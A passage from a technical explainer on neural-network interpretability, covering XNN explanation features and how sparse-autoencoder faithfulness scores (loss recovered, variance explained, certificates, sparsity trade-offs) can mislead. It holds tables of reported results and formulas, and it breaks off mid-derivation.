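| Plain network | 0.130 | 100.0% | 0.98 | 0.87 | 94.9% | 0.35 |
| Autoencoder with faithfulness loss | 0.198 | 99.98% | 0.88 | 1.55 | 93.3% | 0.46 |
| Autoencoder without it | 4.00 | 69.3% | 0.63 | 4.66 | 88.4% | 0.27 |
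| Lasso | 3.79 | 71.5% | 1.21 | 4.34 | 88.6% | 0.47 |

All these values are for test images. The bird logits usually lie between 0 and 50, so an error of 0.166 is small. Compared with the plain network, the XNN's logit error was 27% higher on birds and 17% higher on rooms, and its heatmaps overlapped less on both. If every pair of heatmaps had the same correlation, the $O_1$ scores on birds would correspond to correlations of about 0.52 for the plain network and 0.41 for the XNN. The XNN's heatmaps are therefore more distinct, but still not close to orthogonal.

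The autoencoder without the faithfulness loss had slightly less overlap than the XNN on birds, but its features were useless for predicting the logit. On rooms, the XNN had the least overlap. The XNN also scored better than the autoencoder that used both losses on every measure in the table, so trying to reconstruct the whole layer seems to have harmed both faithfulness and separation.

Lasso's $O_1$ of 1.21 on birds is misleading because the score rises with the number of features, and Lasso selected about eight neurons per class at the setting used there. If the score included all eight, 1.21 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38 between each pair, which is no worse than the XNN's.

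On locality, an XNN feature for birds covered about seven parts, compared with 11 for the plain network and 13 for a single heatmap of the logit. The layer's own neurons also covered about seven on average, so the XNN came close to what Qi and colleagues regard as the limit for that layer. Many people still thought seven parts were too many for a "local" feature, and *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports that reviewers criticised this score more than any other. Six of the 15 parts are on the head, where a slightly blurred heatmap touches several at once. For rooms, the score was similar for every method, at 15 or 16 types of object.

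Reviewers also questioned whether the classifiers' decisions really depend on small regions of an image. The group later searched 5,000 ordinary photographs for small regions that would preserve at least 90% of a classifier's confidence. For about 80% of the images, a fifth of the area or less was enough. This supports locality for most images, although about 30% of them had more than one such region.

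### Why label agreement starts so high

A score of 99.99% for labels kept should be compared with the score of a readout that ignores the image and always returns a very low number, which would keep about 99.5% of the labels. Each XNN imitates one logit out of 200, and each bird's test set has 8 to 10 images of that species and 2,000 of others. On an image of another species, the top answer changes only if the imitated logit rises above the winner's, so a very low number leaves the label unchanged.

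The surprising scores are therefore the low ones, about 70%, from Lasso and the autoencoder without the faithfulness loss. A constant would have done better than either method. Both must have predicted too high a logit on hundreds of images of other birds. Qi and colleagues gave extra weight to images of the target species in training, which may have encouraged this.

The XNN exceeds the 99.5% minimum. It changed 0.01% of labels, which amounts to about 40 images over all 200 classes. Even if all of them showed the target bird, the XNN would have kept the label on about 98% of images of the target bird.

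The average logit error has the same weakness. If an XNN were off by 10 on each of nine target birds and by 0.12 on each of the 2,000 others, its average error would be 0.164, close to the reported value. The predicted label would not change either, as long as the target bird's logit remained the highest. Neither score can therefore show how accurately the XNN reproduces the logit on the images that people would most want explained. Reporting the error separately for those images would show this.

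On rooms, about a fifth of the test images show the target class. A readout that always returned a very low number would therefore keep roughly 80% of the labels, and more if the network had already labeled some of the target-class images differently. The autoencoder without the faithfulness loss kept 88% even though its logits were off by 4.66 on average, so the useful part of the scale is between about 88% and 100%. The XNN changed 5.2% of the labels and the unfaithful autoencoder changed 11.6%, a much smaller contrast than the one between their logit errors.

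### Did the pull-away term separate the heatmaps?

The pull-away term penalises features that are active on the same images, while $O_1$ measures whether the features' heatmaps fall on the same pixels. As the bird example showed, either can happen without the other, so a lower $O_1$ is not direct evidence that the term worked.

The journal article includes no baseline that removes only the pull-away term from the XNN. The autoencoder with the faithfulness loss comes closest, but it also lacks the log penalty, so either missing term could explain the difference in overlap.

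The 2017 version is a rough substitute because its objective had no pull-away term. On 30 randomly chosen bird classes, Qi and colleagues measured an $O_1$ of 0.61 for the XNN, 0.89 for the plain network and 0.72 for the autoencoder with the faithfulness loss.

| Reduction in $O_1$ by the XNN | Without pull-away, 30 classes | With pull-away, 200 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with the plain network | 31% | 33% |
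| Compared with the autoencoder with faithfulness loss | 14% | 25% |

Most of the gain over the plain network appeared before the pull-away term was added. The lead over the autoencoder grew afterward, but the two experiments used different classes, and the earlier objective penalized large weights. The locality score was 1.97 in both. These results suggest that selective reconstruction produced most of the gain. The pull-away term may have helped a little or not at all, and only a comparison on the same classes with $\eta$ set to zero could settle this.

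The heatmaps may also be at fault. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* acknowledges that ExcitationBP was not always reliable. Later research found that it and similar methods tend to highlight conspicuous areas such as strong edges, whether or not the classification depends on them. This problem affects $O_1$, $O_2$ and locality, as well as the names people give to features. One feature for bedrooms highlighted the corners of picture frames and windows. This surprised Qi and colleagues, who took the feature to be a general concept of rectangles that the network uses. It could be, but a heatmap that follows edges would tend to highlight the same corners even if the network had no such concept.

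### Simpler features and earlier layers

Lasso tests whether a few of the layer's own neurons would work as well as learned features. They did much worse. On 30 bird classes, the error was 3.70 with an average of eight neurons, 2.99 with 21, 1.84 with 68 and 1.03 with 232. On rooms, 1,782 neurons had an error of 1.31, while the XNN's five features had 1.03.

This comparison favours the XNN because Lasso can only take a weighted sum of neurons, whereas the XNN's encoder has several layers and can compute nonlinear combinations. The L1 penalty also shrinks Lasso's weights, just as it shrinks feature values in an SAE. The results rule out short weighted sums of neurons, but they don't show how much of the XNN's advantage comes from learning new features and how much from having a more powerful encoder.

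The XNN worked much worse on the convolutional layers, which come earlier in the network and keep a separate set of numbers for each position in the image. Qi and colleagues built a convolutional version of the XNN and attached it after each of the bird classifier's five pooling layers, which reduce the resolution of the image.

| Pooling layer | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.63 | 10.88 |
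| 2 | 3.53 | 9.16 |
| 3 | 4.07 | 8.94 |
| 4 | 2.61 | 5.85 |
| 5 | 2.77 | 3.95 |

The fifth pooling layer comes immediately before the fully connected layers, but its test error is 24 times the ordinary XNN's error of 0.166 one step later. The change in design may explain part of the increase, since the convolutional XNN processes each position separately until its last layer. The large gaps between training and test errors in the early layers are a sign of overfitting. Qi and colleagues concluded that without faithfulness, the XNN no longer explains the network. The method therefore succeeds only in layers that come after most of the computation needed for recognition.

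On a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the convolutional XNN still produced intelligible features. For the digit 4, the two most important were a pair of vertical lines and a horizontal line in the middle. But the test error was 2.04, so these features leave out much of what determines the logit.

### Covering up the rest of the image

If the heatmaps show everything the network relies on, the network should still recognise the bird from the highlighted pixels alone. In the earlier version of the test, Qi and colleagues blacked out every pixel whose heatmap value was below a fixed fraction of the maximum, used an algorithm to fill in the gaps, and ran the classifier on the result. With a threshold of 10%, accuracy was 78% for the XNN's five heatmaps and 55% for a single heatmap of the logit, compared with 88% on the original images.

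Five heatmaps can easily highlight more pixels than one, which would make the task easier. The journal article removes this advantage by keeping the same number of pixels for both methods:

| Pixels kept | XNN heatmaps | Single heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 67.7% | 67.1% |
| 500 | 74.6% | 73.8% |
| 1,000 | 83.0% | 82.6% |

The difference almost disappears. The XNN divides the evidence into separate heatmaps, which a single heatmap can't do, but it doesn't find noticeably better evidence.

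### Can people use the features?

Qi and colleagues asked 30 people to sort unlabelled pictures, ten at a time, into groups. One set showed four similar species of gull, and the other showed four types of breast cancer cell. Participants sorted some batches without help, some with a single heatmap for each picture, and some with seven heatmaps from an XNN that explained all four classes at once. In a separate study, 14 people used single heatmaps from another method, DeepLIFT.

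The score was *purity*, measured against the network's own predictions. Purity usually means the share of pictures that belong to the most common class in their group.

| Help given | Gulls | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 75% |
| One heatmap, ExcitationBP | 62% | 70% |
| One heatmap, DeepLIFT (separate study) | 58% | 69% |
| Seven heatmaps, XNN | 72% | 79% |

Purity can be high by chance when the groups are small. Sorting ten pictures at random into four groups of two or three would give an average purity of about 54% to 59%, depending on how many of each species the batch contained. People without help were therefore probably guessing on the gulls. A single heatmap barely improved their results, while the XNN's 72% is a real gain over chance.

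On the cells, people did significantly better with the XNN than with a single heatmap, but not significantly better than with no help. The single heatmaps seem to have made them slightly worse at the task. According to the retrospective, participants quickly learned to sort the cells almost as well as the network did, so an explanation could add little.

Participants may have done better on the gulls without understanding the features. Above each of the seven heatmaps, they saw how much that feature contributed to the prediction, with positive values in red and negative ones in blue. Pictures that the network assigned to the same species would tend to have similar patterns of contributions, so participants could have sorted them by the numbers and ignored the birds. Qi and colleagues don't mention such numbers for the single heatmaps. Showing the seven heatmaps without the numbers would test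 this explanation.

Participants rated the XNN significantly more helpful than the single heatmap, although on the gulls they were no more confident in their answers with it. Such ratings are weak evidence. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports that in many of the group's studies, simple heatmaps increased people's trust in a network without improving their predictions of its output, and sometimes made those predictions worse. It recommends asking people to predict the behaviour of several networks of different quality, so that their own skill at recognising birds isn't mistaken for an understanding of the network.

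Neither study showed participants features from the plain network or from the autoencoder with full reconstruction. They compared seven heatmaps with one or none, so we can't tell from their results whether the reconstruction loss or the pull-away term made the features easier to use.

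## What can a high faithfulness score hide?

The XNN's 99.99% label agreement is less impressive given that a readout could get 99.5% by ignoring the image. Scores for SAEs can mislead in the same way. Many of them are fractions, which can be close to 1 despite a real failure if the denominator is very large.

### Baselines that are too easy to beat

Loss recovered measures how much better a reconstruction does than deleting a layer's activations, as a fraction of the damage the deletion causes. Setting the residual stream to zero leaves the later layers with no information about the text, so the model does about as badly as random guessing, or worse. Almost any reconstruction does much better than that. Language models also improve slowly with more training, so a rise in loss that looks tiny on this scale can set a model back by most of its training. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025)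 reports that Gao and colleagues found reconstruction errors could degrade a model as much as cutting its pretraining computation to 10%.

The damage is easier to see on ordinary tasks. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) replaced the activation vectors at layer 12 of Gemma-2B with reconstructions from 64 active features. The loss rose from 5.94 to 6.41 bits per token (one bit is 0.69 in the natural-logarithm units used so far). Guessing uniformly over the vocabulary would give a loss of 17.97 bits, so the reconstructions kept 96% of the original model's improvement over guessing. But on WinoGrande, where each question has two possible answers, accuracy fell from 61.9% to 55.5%, a loss of more than half of the model's lead over random guessing. On HellaSwag, which has four possible answers, it fell from 54.7% to 45.5%, a loss of nearly a third of the lead.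 GPT-2 small lost at most one percentage point on these tasks, but its original accuracy on WinoGrande was only 51%, barely above chance.

It helps to report the rise in loss along with the size or training budget of a weaker model with the same loss, and accuracy on tasks the original model does well.

Variance explained has a similar problem. In many language models, a few entries of the activation vector take enormous values on certain tokens, mostly regardless of the input. These massive activations make other tokens direct their attention to those tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that they can put 70% to 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer along a single direction, the first principal component. SAEs rebuild this component almost perfectly. If it holds a share $w$ of the variance, then

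$$\text{share unexplained elsewhere} \approx \frac{\text{share unexplained overall}}{1 - w}$$

Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but most of that variance lay in a single component, and the SAEs left 33% of the rest unexplained. Llama-3.1-8B also had a dominant component, mostly because of the first token of each text. Leaving that token out reduced the component's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share was still 99.7% without the first token.

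Massive activations can also distort intervention tests. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the loss rose when they deleted each one. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no close match in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. The SAE had rebuilt the dominant component from several features that each pointed partly in other directions, and those other parts cancelled out. Deleting one feature upset the cancellation. The resulting rise in loss came mostly from how the SAE had divided up the component, so it was poor evidence that the network used the feature.

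To fix this, they remove the component before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features then had a match, and substitution did up to 44% less damage with the same number of active features.

A personal research log, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), describes a related effect of model size. With the number of active features fixed, variance explained in the middle layers can look better in larger models because their activations vary more, even while replacing those activations with their reconstructions preserves the model's behaviour less well.

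### Averages that hide failures

Suppose a reconstruction is perfect on 99% of tokens but raises the loss by 3 on the 1% that involve arithmetic, which cuts the probability of the correct token to a twentieth. The average loss rises by only 0.03. If deleting the layer raises the average loss by 8, the loss recovered is 99.6%.

An average score can hide the loss of rare features. In a test on Llama-3-8B, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal barred the SAE from using any feature that had appeared fewer than 50 times in 2.24 million tokens. This removed about 14% of the dictionary, and 89% of test inputs would have used at least one of the missing features, but the average loss stayed at 6.21 bits. An explanation that depended on one of those features would have failed without affecting the score.

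Larger dictionaries don't necessarily help with tokens that are hard to reconstruct. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) compared SAEs of different sizes on the same layer of Gemma 2 9B. Multiplying a smaller SAE's error on each token by a constant predicted much of the variation in a larger SAE's error across tokens, so the larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens. Training may contribute to this, since *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs trained on synthetic data recovered mainly the most frequent features.

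A faithfulness score also depends on the text used to measure it. He and colleagues tested their Qwen3 SAEs on held-out pages from the collection of educational web text used for training. That guards against memorisation, but it can't show how the SAEs would do on other kinds of text, such as code. Their comparison of sparsity levels also averages over all layers, including one attention layer where the larger dictionary's reconstructions were much worse than elsewhere.

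Extreme values can also push up an average. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a forum post of preliminary results, examined a circuit in Gemma-2-2B, meaning a set of about 1,000 features and other components that should be enough for the model to choose the right verb form. The researchers mean-ablated everything outside the circuit and measured the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verbs. They then scaled the result so that the full model scored 1 and a fully mean-ablated model scored 0. If the full model gives the two verbs similar logits, this scale divides by a number close to zero and the score can be enormous.

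The circuit's average faithfulness score was 0.83, but it was 0.53 on the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts where the model strongly preferred the right verb. Few of those prompts scored near 0.53, because the circuit worked on about half of them and failed almost completely on the rest. Some of the drop from 0.83 could be due to the different selection of prompts, but neither average showed the near-complete failures, which were visible in a plot of the individual scores.

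### Scores that the features did not earn

In an imitation test, a flexible readout can compute the answer itself. In the earlier example, the network outputs 1 when an odd number of concepts are present. If the features are the concepts, a readout with enough hidden units can learn to tell odd from even and match the network perfectly. It would do just as well on the network's raw input. The score therefore shows that the features contain the necessary information, but not how much of the computation the network has already done.

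A readout that only takes weighted sums can do less of the computation itself, but the encoder can then do more of it, as it can in the XNN. A useful control is to train the same readout on the network's input, on an earlier layer and on random features. Only the gain in faithfulness over these controls should be credited to the features.

Researchers who trace circuits through SAE features often keep each layer's reconstruction error as an extra term, called an error node. With every error node included, the model reproduces the original output exactly, no matter how poor the features are. In the verb experiment, swapping in error nodes from prompts that called for the other verb form pushed the model towards that form. The errors therefore seem to carry information that the features miss about the sentence. Researchers who report a circuit's score should state whether it includes error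 nodes, and what the score is without them.

### What is in the reconstruction error?

In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that replacing a residual-stream activation in GPT-2 small with its SAE reconstruction changed the next-token probabilities, measured by KL divergence, 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. This suggested that SAEs were making systematic errors to which the model was unusually sensitive.

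Gurnee's random errors were an unrealistic comparison because they were equally likely to point in any direction, whereas real activation vectors vary much more in some directions than in others. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) instead used the difference between two activation vectors from other tokens, scaled to the same length as the SAE's error. These perturbations generally did about as much damage as the SAE's errors, although the match varied considerably between layers. SAE errors are therefore probably not exceptionally harmful for their size.

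Engels and colleagues studied the errors directly. They looked for a single matrix $B$ that would predict the error from the original activation vector:

$$x - \hat{x} \approx Bx$$

If an SAE's only fault is that it has no feature for some direction $u$ of length 1, its error is $(u \cdot x)\,u$, which a matrix applied to $x$ can predict perfectly. If the encoder chooses the wrong features on some inputs, the error is usually not linear in $x$. The part of the error that a matrix can predict is therefore a rough sign of features that a larger SAE might still learn.

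Across SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the matrix typically predicted about half of the error, with a range of 15% to 72%. A similar method predicted 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length. Shrinkage alone doesn't explain this pattern. An SAE that understates every activation vector by 10% does make a perfectly predictable error, but if shrinkage were the only cause, the predicted errors would have had a cosine similarity near 1 with the activation vectors, and it was only about 0.5.

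The unpredictable, or nonlinear, part of the error was harder to reduce. In the middle layers, with the number of active features fixed, it stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew. In some other layers it shrank slightly. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part separately, the SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. A slower search for the best code lowered the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. Both parts raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size. Any claim that the nonlinear part would persist in much larger dictionaries is an extrapolation.

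*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) supports the view that the linearly predictable part of an SAE's error comes from missing features. On Gemma-2-9B, SAEs trained only on clinical text left a smaller error than general-purpose SAEs did, and less of that error was linearly predictable. The specialised SAEs seem to have had room for features that the general-purpose ones left out.

Delisle and Tan's results suggest that some of the error comes from the training procedure. Removing the dominant component before training reduced the error in the other directions by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models they tested, and a substantial error remained in every case. Researchers often call this remaining error "dark matter", though Shi and colleagues point out that the term covers several different measurements. They treat constantly active signals as a proposed explanation, since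 nobody has yet identified the features that would account for the remaining error. They add that a feature spread over several layers need not cause a reconstruction error in any one layer.

### Why errors compound across layers

Most of these tests replace one layer at a time, but a full explanation of a network would use features at every layer. Suppose a model has 26 layers, and replacing any one of them raises the loss by 0.1. If deleting a layer raises the loss by 8, each layer scores about 99%. Even if the increases just add up, replacing all 26 layers raises the loss by 2.6, which cuts the typical probability of the correct token to 7% of what it was.

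The total effect of substituting several SAEs at once can exceed the sum of their separate effects. Later layers may amplify an error, and earlier substitutions change the activation vectors that each later SAE receives, so its inputs differ from those it was trained on. The total can also be smaller than the sum if several SAEs miss the same information, because the model can lose it only once.

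Reconstruction errors are especially harmful in the residual stream. A reconstruction there replaces everything the earlier layers have contributed, while a reconstruction of an MLP block's output replaces only that block's contribution. In the verb experiment, removing the error nodes from the residual stream did far more damage than removing those from the MLP and attention outputs.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal measured how errors grow in Llama-3-8B by replacing one layer and comparing the altered and original runs after each further block. Errors introduced at layers 4 and 8 grew sharply within one or two blocks and ended with a KL divergence above 11 bits. Errors at layers 12 to 20 started smaller but built up over more blocks, and those at layers 24 to 30 started small and barely grew. Later layers had better reconstructions and fewer blocks left to amplify the errors. The differences between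 layers were much weaker in GPT-2 small, so the pattern does not hold for every model.

### A certificate for faithfulness

A measured score applies only to the text researchers tested. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal developed a way to turn such measurements into a guarantee about all text of the same kind. The guarantee, which they call a certificate, is an upper limit on the original model's average loss, calculated using the SAE.

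They start with an ordinary substitution at one layer and call the altered model the *SAE-based proxy*. They run it on 2.24 million tokens of web text and collect every feature that is among the 64 strongest on at least one token into a feature pool. A restricted version of the proxy can use only features from this pool.

On new text, they measure the restricted proxy's average loss $L$, the average absolute difference $g$ between the losses of the model and the unrestricted proxy, and the share $q$ of inputs that need a feature from outside the pool. If $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference between two losses, the model's true average loss $R$ satisfies

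$$R \leq L + g + \Delta q$$

On average, the model's loss exceeds the unrestricted proxy's by at most $g$. The two proxies' losses differ only when the pool lacks a needed feature, and then by at most $\Delta$. Ordinary cross-entropy has no upper limit, but averaging every prediction with a uniform guess over the vocabulary keeps all probabilities above zero and makes $\Delta$ about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B.

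The quantities in this inequality are averages over all possible text. With measured values from $N$ inputs, marked by hats, the limit holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if it includes an allowance for sampling error:

$$R \leq \hat{L} + \hat{g} + \Delta \hat{q} + 2\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{2N}} + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(6/\delta)}{2N}}$$

At layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, with 10,000 inputs and $\delta = 0.05$, this gives 6.206 + 0.915 + 0.049 + 0.748, or about 7.92 bits. The guarantee holds even if the SAE is poor, provided that the test inputs are independent samples from the text distribution in question and that the model, SAE and pool were fixed before testing.

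A stricter version holds for every possible pool of the same size at once, so it needs a larger allowance. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a certificate non-vacuous, or informative, if it is below the loss of a uniform guess. The stricter version needed at least 2,000 inputs to meet this standard on GPT-2 small. On Gemma-2B it needed 3,008, and on Llama-3-8B it needed 5,008. The values below are for those sample sizes, in bits.

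| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's measured loss | 7.19 | 5.94 | 5.30 |
| Restricted proxy's measured loss | 7.39 | 6.41 | 6.21 |
| Limit calculated without the SAE | 7.62 | 6.34 | 5.59 |
| Limit calculated through the SAE | 9.18 | 8.34 | 8.24 |
| Stricter limit through the SAE | 13.96 | 16.91 | 16.46 |
| Uniform guess | 15.62 | 17.97 | 16.97 |

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that the limit calculated without the SAE is always tighter. They want to test whether the SAE preserves enough of the model's behaviour to support any useful limit. But beating a uniform guess is a very low standard, with the same weakness as zero-ablation. Layer 20 of Llama-3-8B passed the stricter test with 450,000 inputs, although the proxy and the model agreed on the most probable token only 36% of the time. The proxy's accuracy on HellaSwag was 44.1%, compared with the model's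 63.4%. Layers 4 to 16 could not pass with any amount of data.

Some of the limit's looseness would remain even with unlimited data. The proxy's loss already includes most of the damage from reconstruction, and adding $g$ counts it again. At layer 30, this turns a model loss of 5.29 bits into a limit of at least 7.17. The term for missing features is even looser because it assumes the worst possible damage each time. When Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal removed the rare features, the limit rose from 7.92 to 22.89 bits, while the proxy's measured loss hardly changed.

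One step of their proof addresses faithfulness more directly, by limiting the true value of $g$ to at most $\hat{g} + \Delta\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2N)}$. For layer 30 and 10,000 inputs, this is about 1.15 bits, so we can be 95% confident that substitution changes the loss by no more than that on average over similar text. However, each input is a sequence of 32 tokens, and increases and decreases in the loss within a sequence can still cancel.

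The results also depend on how many features the test keeps. The Llama SAE was trained with 192 active features per token, but the main experiments kept only 64. At layer 30, the stricter certificate needed about 774,000 inputs with 16 features and 1,008 with 128. The poor results at early layers may therefore be partly due to keeping fewer features than the SAE was trained to use.

As a control, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept the feature values but assigned them to the wrong feature directions. The loss gap grew substantially in all three models, so the match between values and directions matters. They point out that a dictionary of features nobody could interpret might also pass this control.

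### What a report of faithfulness should state

A careful report should make each of these problems visible:

- The layer, the kind of text and the number of active features, including whether that number matches the one used in training.
- The loss before and after substitution, the type of ablation behind any percentage, and if possible a weaker model with a similar loss.
- The variance explained with any dominant component left out.
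- The spread of the damage over individual tokens or prompts, with separate results for rare features and specialised text.
- For an imitation test, the size of the readout and its score on the control inputs.
- For a circuit, the score with and without error nodes.
- Whether the researchers replaced layers one at a time or together. Scores for single layers can't be combined into a score for the whole network.

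## How much faithfulness does sparsity cost, and can the number of active features be wrong?

An SAE that can use more features on each token can usually reconstruct the activations more accurately, so a faithfulness score is hard to judge without knowing the SAE's L0. To show the trade-off, researchers train several SAEs that differ only in their sparsity setting and plot each one's error against its L0. The error can be the squared error of the reconstruction or the rise in the model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. Researchers call one training method a Pareto improvement over another if it has a lower error at every L0.

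How much sparsity reduces faithfulness depends heavily on the layer. Braun, Taylor and colleagues measured this in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), using ordinary SAEs with an L1 penalty on GPT-2 small, which has a loss of 3.14 when unaltered. With an L0 of about 70 to 75, replacing a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised the loss by 0.02 at layer 2, 0.14 at layer 6 and 0.20 at layer 10. At layer 6, the increase grew from 0.14 to 0.23 when L0 was reduced from 69 to 43.

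The Gemma-2-2B SAEs of Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues give a flatter curve, since doubling L0 raised variance explained and loss recovered by at most two percentage points. Park and colleagues trained SAEs at four sparsity levels on their search model and tested whether the features were interpretable. They gave a language model the nine passages on which a feature was strongest, plus one random passage on which it was inactive, and asked it to find the odd one out, where guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

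| Active features | NMSE | Ranking score kept | Odd passage found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.190 | 80% | 86% |
| 48 | 0.164 | 83% | 83% |
| 64 | 0.146 | 84% | 81% |
| 128 | 0.107 | 90% | 76% |

The ranking score measures how close a relevant document is to the top of the search results. Each increase in the number of active features made the results more faithful and the features harder to recognise.

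Every point on such a curve needs its own training run. Gao and colleagues found that allowing a finished TopK SAE slightly more active features than in training reduced its error, but allowing many more increased it substantially. They could prevent this increase by also training the SAE to reconstruct with four times as many active features, which slightly reduced accuracy at the original setting.

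### What a larger dictionary changes

Comparisons at equal L0 are fair only if the dictionaries are the same size, because an active feature from a larger dictionary carries more information. Gao and colleagues point out the extreme case, an unlimited dictionary with one feature active at a time. That dictionary is the lookup table again, and no other dictionary could score better on the trade-off curve.

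For TopK SAEs on GPT-4, they fitted a formula for the normalised squared error with $n$ features, of which $k$ are active:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26\ln k \,-\, 0.017\ln n \,-\, 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085\ln k}$$

It applies only when $k$ is small, since reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the width of the layer. For two dictionary sizes and two sparsity levels, the formula gives:

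| | 32 active | 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 features | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 16.8 million features | 0.30 | 0.23 |

With 32 active features, making the dictionary 128 times larger removes less than a third of the error. The second term of the formula doesn't contain $n$, so a larger dictionary wouldn't reduce it. That term accounts for 0.20 of the error with 32 active features and 0.18 with 128, which is most of the error left in the larger dictionary. Gao and colleagues had not expected this remainder, and suggested that the activations might contain unstructured noise. The nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues later measured may be part of the same remainder.

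Within the GPT-4 family, larger models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error with 32 active features. The largest SAE, with 16 million features, recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss relative to zero-ablation, but its reconstructions left GPT-4 performing like a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

Adding features to a dictionary doesn't always help. On the attention outputs of Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found that dictionaries of 65,000 features preserved the model's performance less consistently across layers than dictionaries of 16,000 with the same L0. They suggest that the larger dictionaries split stable features into finer, less consistent ones, but they didn't test this.

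### Training on the output instead of the activations

Part of the cost of sparsity comes from features that the model doesn't need, like $x_1$ in the two-neuron layer, which has most of the variance but no effect on the output. Braun and colleagues avoid this by training the SAE *end to end*. They put its reconstruction into the model, run the later layers with their weights fixed, and penalise the change in the output:

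$$D_{\text{KL}}(\hat{y} \,\|\, y) + \phi \sum_i |c_i|$$

Here $y$ is the original distribution over next tokens, $\hat{y}$ is the distribution after the substitution, and $\phi$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. This objective doesn't include reconstruction error. In the two-neuron layer, it would select $x_2$.

Different activations can lead to the same output, so the SAE could learn features that produce the right prediction by a route through the later layers that the model doesn't normally use. To reduce this risk, Braun and colleagues trained another version with an extra penalty on the squared difference between the altered and original activations at every later layer. The SAE can still leave out anything in its own layer that has no effect on later layers.

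Both versions needed far fewer active features than ordinary SAEs for a similar rise in loss. The table shows the rise in loss in brackets.

| Layer of GPT-2 small | L0, ordinary | L0, end-to-end | L0, end-to-end with later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.5 (0.016) | 33.4 (0.020) | 36.2 (0.015) |
| 6 | 69.4 (0.144) | 27.5 (0.145) | 36.8 (0.124) |
| 10 | 162.7 (0.122) | 62.3 (0.131) | 70.2 (0.144) |

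They also used fewer features overall. At layer 6, about 26,000 features were alive in the ordinary SAE, compared with 22,000 in the end-to-end SAE and 15,000 in the version with later layers. So roughly half of an ordinary SAE's active features on a typical token seem to represent things that have little effect on the next-token prediction.

The main practical drawback was slower training, which took 2 to 3.5 times as long because every step has to run the later layers. Ordinary SAEs didn't noticeably improve with twice the training data or a dictionary two-thirds larger, so the extra computation doesn't explain the advantage.

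The plain end-to-end version's reconstructions led to much larger errors in the activations of later layers, and two SAEs trained from different random starts learned quite different features. Many sets of features can evidently produce nearly the same output, and a substitution test can't show which set resembles the model's computation. When the objective also included the later layers, the features were about as repeatable as an ordinary SAE's, and the errors near the end of the network were almost the same.

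An end-to-end SAE also has an unfair advantage in a substitution test, because it was trained on nearly the same quantity the test measures. Braun and colleagues reply that a good explanation should account for the model's performance, so training for it directly is reasonable. To test interpretability, they also had one language model describe about 200 features from each SAE and another predict the features' values from the descriptions. At similar L0, the end-to-end version with later layers scored no differently from ordinary SAEs. At similar loss, where its L0 was lower, it scored higher at layers 2 and 6 and about the same at layer 10.

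In 2026, Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues pursued a related idea with SAEs for the "live" directions of Gemma-2-2B, but they estimated the effect on the final layer once, before training, instead of comparing outputs throughout training.

### Two features and one slot

Methods can rank differently on tests of the features themselves than on the trade-off curve, which researchers often use to rank them. Brzozowski and Chung report that, at matched L0, their constraint on the SAE encoder gives a Pareto improvement in reconstruction. In one test of the features, researchers train a classifier to predict a person's profession from data in which profession and gender are correlated. They then delete the features that carry gender and check whether the classifier becomes more accurate on balanced data. On Gemma-2-2B, ordinary SAEs did slightly better on this test up to an L0 of about 110, and the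 constrained SAEs did better above it.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, make a stronger objection to the ranking. If L0 is too low, an SAE with the correct dictionary has a higher reconstruction error than one with incorrect features, so a method that found the model's true features would look worse on the curve.

For example, suppose an activation vector contains two perpendicular features, each with the value 1 when present. Feature 1 occurs alone on 20% of inputs, feature 2 occurs alone on 20%, both occur on 40%, and neither occurs on the rest. Each feature is therefore present on 60% of inputs, and the two are slightly correlated, because independent features would occur together on only 36%. The SAE has two feature directions, but only one can be active at a time. The encoder computes the activation's component along each feature's direction and keeps the larger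 value.

With the true directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the SAE reconstructs single features perfectly but has to leave one out when both are present. Now tilt the first direction towards the second feature by an angle $\theta$, so that it becomes $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. The squared error is $\sin^2\theta$ when feature 1 is alone and $1 - \sin 2\theta$ when both are present. The average error is

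$$0.2\sin^2\theta + 0.4\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

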